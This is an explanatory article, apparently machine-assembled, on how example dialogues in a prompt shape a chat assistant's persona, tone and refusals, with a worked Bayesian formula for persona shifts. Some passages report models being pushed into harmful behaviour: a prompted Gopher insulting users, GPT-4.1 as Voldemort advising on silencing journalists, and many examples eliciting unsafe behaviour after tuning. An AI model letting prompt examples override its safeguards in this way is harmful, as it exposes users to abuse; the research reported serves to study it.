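# How example dialogues in a prompt shape an AI assistant's persona and compliance

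## Example dialogues, personas and refusals in a chat model

An example dialogue, which researchers also call a demonstration, is a sample exchange between a user and an assistant that a developer writes into a chat model's prompt to show how the model should answer. Developers use example dialogues to set the assistant's tone, format its answers and show what it should decline, without having to retrain the model.

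Suppose a town library wants a chat assistant on its website. The shortest prompt describes the character in a sentence: "You are the library's enquiry desk: friendly, brief, and careful not to give medical advice." A longer version adds three sample exchanges. In the first, a reader asks how to renew a book, and the assistant explains it in two short sentences with no greeting. In the second, a reader asks whether a cold remedy is safe to take with blood pressure tablets. The assistant replies that this is a question for a pharmacist and offers to find the library's guides to common medicines. In the third, a reader asks for detective novels in which the murderer uses poison, and the assistant names a few.

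The developer hopes the exchanges will clarify what the sentence leaves open. "Brief" could mean two sentences or ten, and "careful" could mean a flat refusal, an answer with warnings, or a referral. The poison novels are included because an assistant told to be careful about medicine might refuse a request that contains the word "poison". The developer also hopes the model will generalise, treating a question about sleeping pills like the one about the cold remedy even though no example mentions sleeping pills.

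Vendor advice supports part of the bet. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices*, a guide to the company's Claude models, recommends three to five examples and rates them among the most reliable ways to steer format, tone and structure. That list does not include refusals. The guide also recommends giving the model a role and says even one sentence makes a difference, so the library's short prompt is a serious alternative to examples.

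The library is trying to set a persona. *Personascope* (Berczi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) defines a persona as the character a model is currently speaking as, together with that character's goals, beliefs, values and traits, and distinguishes it from the underlying model. The terse enquiry desk is one persona, and the same model can speak as a pirate for another customer.

A refusal is an answer in which the model declines a request. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, which explains OpenAI's rules for model behaviour, gives the example of a user who wants help making a bomb. Compliance is going along with a request. For example, OpenAI wants the model to generally provide the insults when a user asks for a roast, although its default policy discourages abuse. Researchers usually report a compliance rate, the share of test requests that the model does not refuse. A model that declines 30 requests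 out of 100 has a compliance rate of 70 per cent. A high rate is desirable when the requests are harmless, such as requests for detective novels, but not when they are for help making bombs. Over-refusal means declining a harmless request because it resembles a harmful one, as when a library assistant turns away a reader who wants mysteries about poisoning.

### How the prompt reaches the model

A chat window shows separate messages, but the model receives them as a single sequence of tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes. Hugging Face's documentation page *Chat templates* describes the conversion. The software stores a conversation as a list of messages, each with a role and content. The common roles are "system" for directives on how the model should act, "user" for the person and "assistant" for the model. A template joins the messages into one sequence and typically adds markers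 that show where a turn begins or ends and whose it is. For many models, it then adds the marker that opens an assistant turn. The model continues the sequence from that marker, and a reply is the plausible continuation. Without the marker, the model may continue the user's message instead.

The system prompt is the text the developer places before the conversation to instruct the assistant. In Hugging Face's sample, it is one sentence asking for a friendly chatbot that talks like a pirate. A user asks how many helicopters a human can eat in one sitting, and the reply opens with "Matey" and then explains that helicopters are not food. A description alone was enough for that persona, probably because pirates, unlike town libraries, have a well-known way of talking.

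A base model has learned only to continue a sequence. *Scaling Language Models* (Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2021) reports giving DeepMind's base model Gopher the bare question "What am I thinking?" On separate tries, Gopher produced a first-person story about lying awake after midnight, something like a blog post about the Golden Globes, and a string of further questions. Each could plausibly follow that question on the web, but none answers it. An instruction-tuned model is trained further to follow requests and behave as an assistant. Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B were both tuned from the base model Mistral-7B, but they use different markers for the turns of a chat. Hugging Face warns that using the wrong markers makes such models drastically worse.

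### Two places to put an example

The library's developer can write the three exchanges as text inside the system prompt, where they read as illustrations. OpenAI's *Prompt engineering* describes this as typical. Its sample prompt gives the assistant an identity and some instructions, then lists three product reviews with the correct label for each. Anthropic advises developers to wrap each example in tags so Claude can tell the examples from the instructions.

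Alternatively, the developer can insert the exchanges as if they had already happened. Invented user and assistant turns then alternate in the sequence, followed by the real user's message. Microsoft describes this method in its documentation for chat models. The invented answers have the same markers as genuine ones, so nothing in the format shows that the developer wrote them. The model continues a conversation in which the assistant appears to have talked this way from the start.

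When invented dialogues are included as earlier turns in a conversation, the model may refer back to them as if they had taken place. OpenAI at one time suggested labelling the speakers in such turns as an example user and an example assistant. In a thread on the company's forum, *The best way to refer to example conversation as knowledge source*, a developer who had tried the labels felt that they worked less well than plain conversation history. This is one person's impression, and OpenAI's advice dates from earlier models. From the Claude 4.6 models onward, Anthropic no longer lets developers write the opening words of the model's next reply, but they can still include invented assistant turns earlier in the conversation.

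Where examples are placed in a prompt can change results considerably, though the clearest measurements come from tasks with right answers, not from personas. *Large language models for aspect-based sentiment analysis* (2023) tested how well models pick out what a review praises or faults. Putting six examples in the system message raised GPT-3.5's F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 64.3 to 65.7, while giving the same six as separate turns lowered it to 60.0. GPT-4 seemed to benefit from both placements.

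In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) found a contrary case. On a multiple-choice test, the small model Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points when the prompt held no examples. When two solved examples were put before each question, Llama trailed by 16.6 points. When Li and Ni supplied the same examples as earlier chat turns, Llama's score no longer dropped.

The best place for rules also depends on the model. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) moved an identical block of rules from the system prompt to the user's turn. Adherence rose by 6.6 percentage points for Claude Haiku and fell by 8.7 for Gemini Flash, while Sonnet 5 showed no clear change. *Where to show Demos in Your Prompt* (2025) divides the options further, distinguishing the start from the end of both the system prompt and the user's message. A developer is unlikely to work out the best place by reasoning, so it makes sense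 to try both placements on the model that will be deployed.

### From few-shot prompting to trained assistants

Examples in prompts were first used to demonstrate tasks, not character. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) made the practice famous with GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters. In one task, the prompt gave a few English words with their French translations, then an English word alone for the model to translate. In this process, called in-context learning, the model changes its behaviour in response to its prompt while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same. Each demonstration is called a shot, so a prompt with an instruction and no demonstrations is zero-shot, and one with a single translated word is one-shot. The paper used "few-shot" for as many demonstrations as would fit, typically 10 to 100. Today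 the term usually means a handful, and "many-shot" covers dozens or hundreds.

On the trivia test TriviaQA, GPT-3 scored 64.3 per cent with no examples, 68.0 with one and 71.2 with a few. Brown and colleagues left open whether the model learned from the examples or only recognised a pattern from its training. Recognition seems more likely for a persona, because three exchanges can hardly teach a model what a librarian is, though they can indicate which sort of librarian to imitate.

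A year later two groups used sample conversations to make a base model act as an assistant. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, prompted Anthropic's base models with 14 fictional conversations, about 4,600 words in total, which two of the researchers had written ad hoc. The assistant in them is always polite, helpful and accurate. None of the conversations includes a dangerous request or an attempt at manipulation, so the assistant never has to refuse or resist one. The prompted models nonetheless often avoided harmful behaviour, and the larger ones did better on a set of about fifty test comparisons concerning harm. The examples had thus affected refusals without demonstrating any, which Askell and colleagues found encouraging. A developer who writes examples only to set the tone may therefore also change what the assistant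 declines.

When crowdworkers compared models in head-to-head chats, a prompt with one example conversation seemed to do worse than the full set. The crowdworkers had simple instructions and could barely tell the two largest models apart, so this is weak evidence for any particular number of conversations.

Askell and colleagues also tried to move the effect of the prompt into the model itself. They started from a difference between prompting and training. Show a model the numbers 1 to 63 and it will expect 64 next. Train it on that list instead, and it will not expect to see 64 straight away, though it will pick up the counting once somebody starts. In symbols, a prompt *C* asks the model for P(*X*|*C*), the probability of a text *X* given that *C* came before, whereas training on *C* shifts P(*X*), what the model expects with no prompt at all. Their technique, context distillation, trains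 a new model p_θ to minimise

D_KL( p₀(*X*|*C*) ‖ p_θ(*X*) ),

where p₀ is the original model and D_KL measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The new model then behaves without the prompt roughly as the old one did with it. Raters still preferred the version with the real prompt, but only about 53 per cent of the time.

At DeepMind, Rae and colleagues gave Gopher a prompt that described its role and began a conversation with a fictional user, in which Gopher avoided offensive language and could decline to answer certain questions. They also fine-tuned a second version on about five billion tokens of dialogue. Over 1,400 ratings, people preferred each version half the time. Both versions used the dialogue prompt, so the comparison shows only that fine-tuning added little on top of it.

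The persona was also fragile. Another group used Gopher to generate hostile questions, which led the prompted model to insult the user and recite discriminatory jokes. Occasionally it mentioned an instruction just before breaking it. Rae and colleagues concluded that the prompted Gopher was "still just a language model".

### What examples do to a model that already has a character

Askell and colleagues warned that prompt design might not carry over so easily to models trained by other methods, which developers soon adopted. An assistant's character now comes mainly from training, apart from some later experiments in aligning base models with examples alone. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) studied three open models and traced their default persona, a helpful Assistant, to the training that follows the base stage. According to Anthropic's summary of that work,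 a model learns an enormous cast of characters in the first stage, and the later stage selects one. Lu and colleagues add that the later stage ties the model to that character only loosely.

A set of examples today therefore adjusts a persona that already exists, and some personas are easier to change than others. Berczi and colleagues tried to make models speak as Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter novels. After 32 biographical examples, GPT-4.1 introduced itself as Voldemort, but when asked how a leader could silence critical journalists, it dropped the persona and refused. With a two-sentence system prompt instead, it introduced itself the same way and gave the advice. The examples hardly affected Claude Haiku 4.5. The work is still in progress, and GPT-4.1 also scored the answers, including its own. The examples also conveyed who Voldemort is, whereas the library's would show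 what the assistant does. Still, the results are a good reason not to judge a persona by its voice, and not to assume that examples always have a stronger effect than a description.

Whoever wrote the library's three exchanges needs to check whether the assistant refers questions about sleeping pills to a pharmacist, and whether it would have done so with the one-sentence prompt alone. They also need to check for side effects. The assistant might copy the referral in the second exchange when a reader only wants a cookbook for diabetics, or the clipped tone of the first when someone who has just lost a relative is looking for books on grief. Finally, they need to check that the effect lasts, since a conversation may run to fifty messages and some users will press the assistant to behave differently. Lu and colleagues found that emotional disclosures and questions about the model's own nature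 were especially likely to move models away from their default persona, a change they call persona drift.

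## Estimating how far a set of examples will move a model

Three example exchanges may be too few to change how the library's assistant answers, or the first may already cause most of the change. The outcome depends on how the model uses examples. On one account, it infers from them what kind of character is speaking. On a simpler account, it finds a similar passage earlier in the prompt and copies what came next.

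### Inferring a character or copying a pattern

The inference account comes from Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. It starts with the text that models learn from. A web page usually keeps to one subject and style, so a model predicts the rest of the page better once it has recognised, say, a short biography. Training on such pages therefore rewards a model for working out a hidden property of the document, which Xie and colleagues call a latent concept. Examples in a prompt set off the same process. After "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the next word after "Marie Curie was". In symbols,

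p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | concept, prompt) p(concept | prompt) d(concept).

The model's prediction is an average over all the concepts it has learned, weighted by each concept's probability given the prompt. Each example raises the weight of the concepts that predict it well. After *n* examples, the weight of a wrong concept relative to the right one is proportional to exp(*nr*), where *r* is how much higher the text's log probability is under the wrong concept than under the right one, averaged per example. When *r* is negative, this relative weight shrinks exponentially as examples are added. Xie and colleagues prove that this happens if the examples separate the two concepts by more than the error introduced by stringing unrelated examples together, a pattern that is rare in ordinary documents.

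With a persona, the concept is a character, and the model behaves as if it weighed which character would have produced the exchanges so far and then answered as that character would. A terse enquiry desk is more likely than a chatty all-purpose assistant to have produced the library's three exchanges. Such a desk would also refer a question about sleeping pills to a pharmacist, so the inference account predicts the generalisation the developer wants.

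It also predicts a limit, because a model can only select a character it has already learned. Xie and colleagues trained small models on artificial text generated from five concepts, then tested the models on prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. When the prompts came from concepts absent from the training text, the examples did not help. In some settings, a few examples did worse than none, perhaps because the unfamiliar format was a distraction at first.

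Copying is a simpler explanation. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022), Olsson, Elhage and colleagues studied attention heads, the components that let a model use earlier tokens to predict the next one. An induction head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and makes the token that followed it more likely to come next, so after [A][B] … [A], it makes [B] more likely. Olsson and colleagues suggest that looser versions, which match similar passages as well as identical ones, might account for most in-context learning. Disabling induction heads in small models greatly reduced in-context learning, but for large models they had only correlational evidence.

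If the model only copies the examples, they should mostly affect its replies to similar questions. A question about sleeping pills resembles the one about the cold remedy, so copying could produce the same referral. But a request for help with an angry letter to a landlord resembles nothing in the prompt, so the examples should have little effect on the reply. If the model has instead inferred a character from the examples, that character would shape the reply to this request too. A developer can therefore test which is happening by asking questions that look nothing like the examples.

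Later work on model internals suggests that models use examples in a more abstract way than literal copying. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. They tested 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters, using ten examples per prompt. Disabling function-vector heads substantially reduced accuracy. In models with more than a billion parameters, disabling induction heads while keeping the top function-vector heads reduced accuracy about as little as disabling random heads. The two kinds are related, since many function-vector heads start out as induction heads early in training.

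Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found heads that copy whole words or phrases by meaning. When they disabled the heads that copy single tokens, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A library assistant might in this way restate a referral from its examples without copying the wording or inferring a character.

These experiments did not involve personas, but *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers* (2026) includes one that did. As a prompt supplied more statements typical of a persona, the model's internal state moved towards the direction associated with that persona. The averages cover only three test sequences, so this evidence is suggestive at best. The inference account also has a more practical advantage because it leads to a formula.

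### Deriving the formula

Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, reduce the choice to two characters. One is the target persona, *c*. The other, *c*′, is anything else, which in practice means the model's default. If *x* stands for the examples in the prompt, Bayes' rule gives

p(*c*|*x*) / p(*c*′|*x*) = [p(*c*) / p(*c*′)] × [p(*x*|*c*) / p(*x*|*c*′)].

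The left side is the odds of the target persona after the examples. The first factor on the right is the odds before any example, and the second is how much better the target persona explains the examples than the default does. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

log odds = log starting odds + log evidence ratio.

The two characters are equally likely when the log odds are zero. The target is more likely when they are positive, and the default when they are negative. The log starting odds, which Bigelow and colleagues call *b*, are fixed for a given model and persona.

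The evidence term depends on the number of examples, *N*. Suppose every example shows the answer the target persona would give. None of these answers is out of place for the target, but each one is a mismatch for the default. If every mismatch counted equally, the evidence would grow in proportion to *N*. In practice later examples add less than earlier ones, following a power law that other researchers had found in attacks using many examples. Bigelow and colleagues therefore let the contribution of the *n*th example shrink as *An*^(−α), with α between 0 and 1. Adding up *N* such contributions gives approximately

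∫₀^*N* *An*^(−α) d*n* = [*A*/(1−α)] *N*^(1−α) = γ*N*^(1−α).

Here γ measures how much evidence the examples provide, and α measures how quickly the effect of each additional example shrinks. If α were zero, the hundredth example would count as much as the first.

The last term comes from activation steering, which changes a model's behaviour by adding a direction to its internal state while it runs. Bigelow and colleagues find the direction by recording the internal state on two contrasting sets of inputs, one that fits the persona and one that does not, and subtracting one average from the other. They then add *m* times this direction at a single layer of the model. If the model represents the persona along a straight line in its internal state, the log odds shift by a constant multiple of *m* whatever the prompt contains. Calling the multiple *a*, the complete formula is

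log odds = *am* + *b* + γ*N*^(1−α).

Steering therefore amounts to changing the starting odds. Most developers who rent a model from a company cannot steer it, so for them *m* is zero and the first term disappears.

To turn log odds into a probability, the rule is p = 1/(1 + e^(−log odds)). Plotted against *N*^(1−α), this gives an S-shaped curve that is nearly flat close to 0, steep around 50 per cent and nearly flat again close to 100. The crossover point *N*\*, where the target persona draws level with the default, is where the log odds equal zero. Solving for *N* gives

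*N*\* = [−(*am* + *b*)/γ]^(1/(1−α)).

If *am* + *b* is already positive, the target persona is ahead without any examples and there is no crossover to find.

### A worked example

The values here are invented to show the arithmetic. For a model with no steering (*m* = 0), starting log odds of *b* = −6, γ = 1 and α = 0.5, the formula becomes log odds = −6 + √*N*, so the crossover is at 6² = 36 examples. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with *b* raised to −4, which moves the crossover to 16.

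| Examples | Log odds (*b* = −6) | Probability of the persona (*b* = −6) | Probability of the persona (*b* = −4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | 2% |
| 4 | −4 | 2% | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 98% |

Each row adds 2 to the log odds. The first four examples cover a third of the distance to the crossover, but they raise the probability by less than two percentage points. A developer who asked the model 100 questions after four examples would see about two answers in the new persona and might conclude that the examples had no effect. Going from 16 examples to 36 also adds 2 to the log odds, but it raises the probability by 38 points. A persona can therefore look stable after a few examples and then change quickly as more are added, even though the early examples were already raising the log odds.

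How many examples count as "a few" depends on γ. If each example carried three times as much evidence (γ = 3) and nothing else changed, the probability would be about 5 per cent after one example, 50 per cent after four and 95 per cent after nine.

The library's one-sentence description can reasonably be treated as a change in *b*, which shifts the starting odds, although Bigelow and colleagues did not test descriptions. A sentence that raised *b* from −6 to −4 would have the same effect as adding four examples to a prompt that had none, because both bring the log odds to −4. In a prompt that already had 16 examples, it would have the same effect as adding 20 more.

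In *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026) also measure a description's value in examples, counting how many more a model would need to do equally well without it. Their task was to predict numbers from a linear rule with five coefficients. For an ideal predictor, a very precise description was equivalent to about 106 examples. A one-in-ten chance that the description belonged to a different task cut its value, before the predictor had seen any examples, to about 4.7 examples, however precise it was. Most of the language models they tested came close to the ideal only with reasoning switched on, so that they wrote out intermediate steps before answering. In this task the value of a precise, reliable description fell slightly as examples accumulated, whereas in the worked example it grows. That growth follows from the assumption of diminishing returns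 and may not hold for every prompt.

### How well the formula fits

To test the formula, Bigelow and colleagues asked a model whether it would say a given statement. The questions covered five traits that assistants normally lack, with 1,000 questions for each: psychopathy, Machiavellianism, narcissism, moral nihilism and the belief that life has no meaning. The examples were earlier chat turns in which the assistant had given the persona's answer, Yes or No. The researchers then measured the probability that the model would give the persona's answer to a new question.

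The persona answers Yes to half of the statements and No to the other half, so a model that just repeated the most common answer would match the persona only half the time. Such repetition therefore can't explain the rising curve. A model could still produce a rising curve by finding the most similar earlier statement and reusing its answer, so the experiment supports the formula more strongly than it supports the inference account behind it.

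The main results come from Llama-3.1-8B. For each trait, the researchers tested every combination of 25 example counts, from 0 to 128, and 29 steering strengths, averaging over 100 random sequences of examples for each combination. They fitted the four numbers *a*, *b*, γ and α to these 725 averages. On held-out data, the correlation between the formula's predictions and the model's behaviour was 0.98 overall and 0.97 for the crossover points. For two models of similar size, the correlations were 0.98 overall and 0.91 for the crossover points with Qwen-2.5-7B, and 0.97 for both with Gemma-2-9B.

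The held-out results were only for steering strengths within the range tested. Bigelow and colleagues set aside a few neighbouring strengths at a time, fitted the formula to the rest, and predicted the results for those they had set aside. They did not predict the results for a new persona, or use results with 8 examples to predict those with 64, which is the prediction a developer would most want. The steering term also breaks down at high strengths, where the answers drift towards chance, and steering had no clear effect on the small model Phi-4-mini.

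The best evidence on forecasting comes from *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning* (Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues, 2024), which derives a related formula from the same idea. Arora and colleagues trained small models on artificial text, fitted the formula to the first 5 per cent of each learning curve and predicted the remaining 95 per cent. The formula's average error was 0.049, compared with 0.062 for the best of three alternatives. On seven real models, with 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, all four formulas fitted the full curves about equally well, so the researchers do not claim to have shown that language models are Bayesian.

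They also compared the base version of Llama-3.1-8B with its instruction-tuned version. Tuning lowered the starting probability of unsafe behaviour, but the behaviour still appeared with enough examples. In terms of Bigelow and colleagues' formula, tuning lowered *b* and left the effect of examples largely intact. If that holds generally, training an assistant increases the number of examples needed to reach the crossover but doesn't remove it.

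### Applying the formula to a real prompt

The library cannot use a crossover point from these experiments, because the point depends on the model and the examples. The main models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters. When Bigelow and colleagues repeated the test on Llama-3.1-70B, the formula fitted just as well (0.98), but the model adopted the personas after only a few examples, so a figure from a small model could be far too high for a large one. Narcissism took more examples than the other four traits and responded less to weak steering, possibly because its statements give a weaker signal. Arora and colleagues found that longer examples had more effect in their artificial text, so three full exchanges from an enquiry desk probably carry more evidence than three one-word answers.

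The library's persona, a polite assistant that gives short answers, is also already close to the model's default, unlike a psychopath. When Bigelow and colleagues tried traits that models readily claim, such as an interest in science or music, the correlation fell to 0.87. That is still high, but the formula was least accurate for the kind of persona most developers want.

A bigger concern is that the questions measure how a model describes itself, while a developer worried about refusals needs to know how it behaves. A model can agree that it would say something ruthless without giving users ruthless advice. As with GPT-4.1's Voldemort, it can pass the crossover on questions about itself while its behavior stays the same.

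The formula also allows for only two personas. A sentiment task with three possible labels gave a correlation of 0.96, but the model needed many more examples to learn it, and the formula still considered only two options, the usual labels and the switched ones. A library assistant has more ways to be partly right. For example, it could adopt the short answers but ignore the referrals, which a single probability of "the persona" would not show.

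The smooth curve is an average over 100 random prompts, but a developer deploys only one. Any single set of examples may lie well above or below the curve, and even reordering the same examples can make a difference. Free text is likely to be more uneven still. In *Stories in Space* (Bigelow, Sarfati and colleagues, 2026), a model rated how happy or sad a story was after each sentence. The ratings rose and fell with the plot, and the amount of evidence varied enormously from one passage to the next. In the library's prompt, the exchange about the cold remedy may do more to establish a careful character than ten exchanges about renewing books.

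Models also don't follow Bayes' rule exactly. If a consistent Bayesian updates on outcomes drawn from its own predictions, its forecast should not drift on average. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) reports that Falck and colleagues found such drift in language models and concluded that they are not Bayesian in general. *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization* (2025) accepts that models don't update exactly as Bayes' rule requires, but argues that their predictions can stay close to it overall. Approximate agreement would be good enough for a developer if the errors were small and predictable.

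A recent experiment suggests that the effects of examples are not always predictable. In *Same Answer, Different Future*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave nine open models, with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, either a written-out record of coin tosses or a summary of the counts, which contains the same evidence about the coin. They then added new tosses and calculated how many new tosses the original evidence was worth. Evidence from 64 tosses should be worth 64 new ones. The calculated value ranged from 20 to 53 for the record and from 9 to 151 for the summary, and the largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest.

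Li and colleagues conclude that a model estimates the strength of its evidence from the text each time rather than keeping a running count. When three of the models reasoned first and wrote down the counts, the same 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67, whether presented as a summary or a record. Among commercial models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 treated both forms as about 64 tosses, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the record.

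Li and colleagues' finding about coin tosses may not carry over to personas, but it bears on the library's choice between a description and examples. In the formula, a unit of log odds has the same effect whether it comes from a description or from examples. If the finding does carry over, a description and a set of examples could produce the same answers at the start of a conversation but weaken at different rates when a user pushes against them.

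The developer can still use the formula to plan a measurement on the model the library will deploy. The developer asks a batch of test questions with no examples, then with, say, two, four, eight and sixteen, drawing a new selection of examples for each question. Converting each share of in-character answers, p, to log odds, ln[p/(1−p)], shows whether the examples are having an effect before the share visibly changes. Very small shares are hard to measure by counting, since 100 answers will not reliably distinguish 0.2 per cent from 2 per cent. If the provider reveals token probabilities, the developer can read the change directly for questions with one-word answers. Otherwise, the developer needs several hundred answers at each step, or a starting share closer to 50 per cent.

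## Choosing examples to set tone and format

Before the library can test how many examples it needs, the person writing them must decide whether to demonstrate the tone or just describe it, how many exchanges to include, how varied and realistic to make them, and where in the prompt to put them. The companies that sell the models offer advice on most of these choices. Their guides cite no published tests of the advice on examples, so it has to be checked against research done elsewhere.

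### Describe or demonstrate

Google gives different advice on whether examples need instructions alongside them. *Prompt design strategies*, a guide to Google's Gemini models, tells developers always to include examples and says they can drop the instructions if the examples are clear enough. Google Cloud's *Include few-shot examples* tells them always to add clear instructions, because a model might otherwise pick up an unintended pattern. Including instructions is safer for a persona. The library's three exchanges fit a brief assistant, but they fit one that never says hello or never asks the reader a question equally well. A one-sentence instruction can rule out those unintended readings.

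OpenAI's recent guides rely more on description. *Using GPT-5.6* warns that labels such as "friendly" are ambiguous and suggests describing the choices that make up a tone, such as how directly to answer, when to acknowledge a problem and whether to sign off. It advises developers to keep examples that meet a product requirement or correct a measured gap. The company reports that leaner prompts raised scores by roughly 10 to 15 per cent in some internal tests, but those tests involved coding agents and are weak evidence about tone. *Using GPT-6.2*, which covers newer models, sets the tone with written instructions alone.

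Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that positive examples of a communication style tend to work better than instructions about what not to do. It compares examples only with prohibitions, so a well-written positive description might work as well as examples.

*Prompting 101* (2026), a post on the programmer's blog Haskell for All, compares two ways of prompting an OpenAI assistant to chat casually. The first prompt told it to be casual, drop capital letters and avoid long messages. The assistant wrote in lower case and opened with "hey cool question", but it still gave a small lecture and finished by offering code examples. The second prompt replaced the description with an invented chat history in which both sides wrote very short messages. Asked the same question, the assistant answered in a few lines and stopped. The blogger tried each prompt in only one conversation, and the invented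 user also asked for "no caps" and "low punctuation". The second prompt therefore both described and demonstrated the style, and the library should probably try that combination first.

Examples may also have less influence on a trained assistant than on a base model. In *Spectrum Tuning*, Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025) compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of three models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Many tasks required a model to adapt to a particular person, such as by predicting someone's next survey answer from their previous ones. Tuning significantly lowered accuracy in 35 of 76 comparisons and raised it in only seven. It did little harm on tests of general knowledge and ability, where examples mainly help a model use what it already knows. Sorensen and colleagues suggest that tuning may give a model strong expectations that are hard to override with examples.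 That would fit the lower starting odds that Arora and colleagues found after tuning.

The closest evidence on tone comes from a test of whether models could imitate ordinary people's writing. *Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) gave each model five samples of one person's writing and a summary of another of their texts, then asked it to write that text in the person's style. The test covered about 400 people, and software trained to recognise their writing judged the results. The models did fairly well with news articles and emails but struggled with blogs and forum posts, where they often fell back on a generic tone. Extra samples helped only a little. The models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, are now old. Still, it should be easier to demonstrate the tone of a plain enquiry-desk assistant through examples than that of a chatty one with a sense of humour.

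### How many examples

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) suggested that three examples could be enough to turn a base model into an assistant. Its prompt, URIAL, consists of a system prompt and three fixed questions with answers. Lin and colleagues rewrote the answers in the style of ChatGPT, with an engaging opening, a list of points where it suited the question, and a short summary. One question asks for the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The example answer comforts the user, explains what is wrong with the idea and suggests alternatives.

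Lin and colleagues then tested several prompts on 1,000 requests. GPT-4 scored the answers to 800 ordinary requests on five qualities, such as helpfulness and depth, and ChatGPT scored the answers to 200 harmful ones for safety. All scores run from 1 to 5, and the average covers all six qualities. These are the results for Llama-2-7B:

| Version | Average | Safety | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
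| Base model, no examples | 2.90 | 1.57 | 162 |
| Base model, plain examples | 3.18 | 1.97 | 87 |
| Base model, examples chosen to resemble each request | 3.72 | 2.17 | 157 |
| Base model, URIAL with three examples | 4.33 | 4.29 | 200 |
| Base model, URIAL with eight examples | 4.37 | 4.97 | 179 |
| Trained chat version | 4.47 | 5.00 | 247 |

URIAL scores much higher than plain examples, but it differs from them in three ways: it has restyled answers, a system prompt that asks for harmless behaviour, and an example of handling a harmful request. Safety alone accounts for about a third of the rise in the average, and we can't tell from the table which change caused it. One clue comes from the larger Llama-2-70B, which didn't need to see a harmful request handled well. With the system prompt and a single restyled example about renewable energy, its safety score was 4.88, compared with 1.50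 with neither. The gain from three examples to eight is just as hard to interpret, because the larger set included a second safety example. Llama-2-7B's helpfulness also fell slightly with eight examples, from 4.22 to 4.08.

In *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024) tested URIAL on nine base models using MT-Bench, a set of two-turn conversations that GPT-4 scores from 1 to 10. The trained version of each model had a higher average score than the base model with URIAL. On the first turn alone, URIAL scored higher with two models, both of which Lin and colleagues had already tested.

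Llama-3-70B with URIAL scored 7.71 on the first turn but 5.09 on the second, while the trained version scored 8.96 and 8.51. Zhao and colleagues suspected that the second-turn score was low because each example stopped after one reply, so none included a follow-up question. When they added a second turn to each example, Llama-3.1-8B's second-turn score rose from 5.31 to 6.44. The library's three exchanges also stop after one reply, so at least one of them should continue with a follow-up from the reader.

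Three random examples from SkillMix, a high-quality dataset, matched URIAL's carefully written ones on one model and beat them on another, while three from a weaker dataset did worse. Some of URIAL's performance also comes from a setting that makes the model always pick its most probable next token. With that setting, one base model scored 6.61 without examples and 7.00 with URIAL.

First-turn scores rose as Zhao and colleagues added good examples, then levelled off somewhere between 10 and 30 examples. Picking the right example was more efficient: of 100 candidates they tried as a fourth example, the best raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 6.95 to 7.61, about as much as adding any number of random examples. A fifth and sixth added only another 0.20. They chose the examples by their scores on the same benchmark, which inflates the result, and the gains on a second benchmark were less consistent.

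The guides have also become more cautious about how many examples to use. In October 2025 Anthropic still told developers that more examples meant better performance. By June 2026 it simply recommended three to five. Google advises developers to experiment to find the right number, and warns that with too many examples a model may fit its answers to them too closely. The levelling-off in Zhao and colleagues' tests is consistent with using a small number, but they tested base models, so the result doesn't directly support "three to five" for a current assistant.

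Some models may do best with no examples. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a test on a small chat-tuned model with 5 billion parameters. Each set of examples used the same maths questions but showed the working in a different style. Examples in natural prose made the model more accurate than it was with no examples, while every other style, including bare equations, made it less accurate. The prose examples averaged 374 characters, close to the 352 the model wrote without examples, so they may have helped because they disrupted its usual writing least. A developer who uses terse examples to get terse answers should check that the answers are still right.

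### Variety, realism and the dispute over content

Anthropic advises developers to choose examples that closely mirror real use, cover unusual cases and vary enough that the model doesn't learn an accidental pattern. OpenAI also recommends a diverse range of inputs, while Google recommends consistent formatting. A developer can follow all three recommendations by keeping constant whatever the assistant should always do and varying the rest. For the library, that means writing every example in the same plain manner but varying the subject, the kind of reader and the length of the answer.

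It is less clear how realistic the examples need to be. In Lin and colleagues' table, choosing examples to resemble each request raised the average score from 3.18 to 3.72, but URIAL's three fixed examples did better. Style may matter more than similarity, although URIAL also had the advantage of a system prompt.

The choice of examples also depends on what a model learns from them. In 2022 Min and colleagues reported that examples with random labels worked almost as well as correctly labelled ones in classification and multiple-choice tasks. A positive review labelled "negative" could still help, apparently because it showed the model what the texts, labels and layout looked like. Yoo and colleagues replied the same year that correct labels matter much more in some set-ups than in others.

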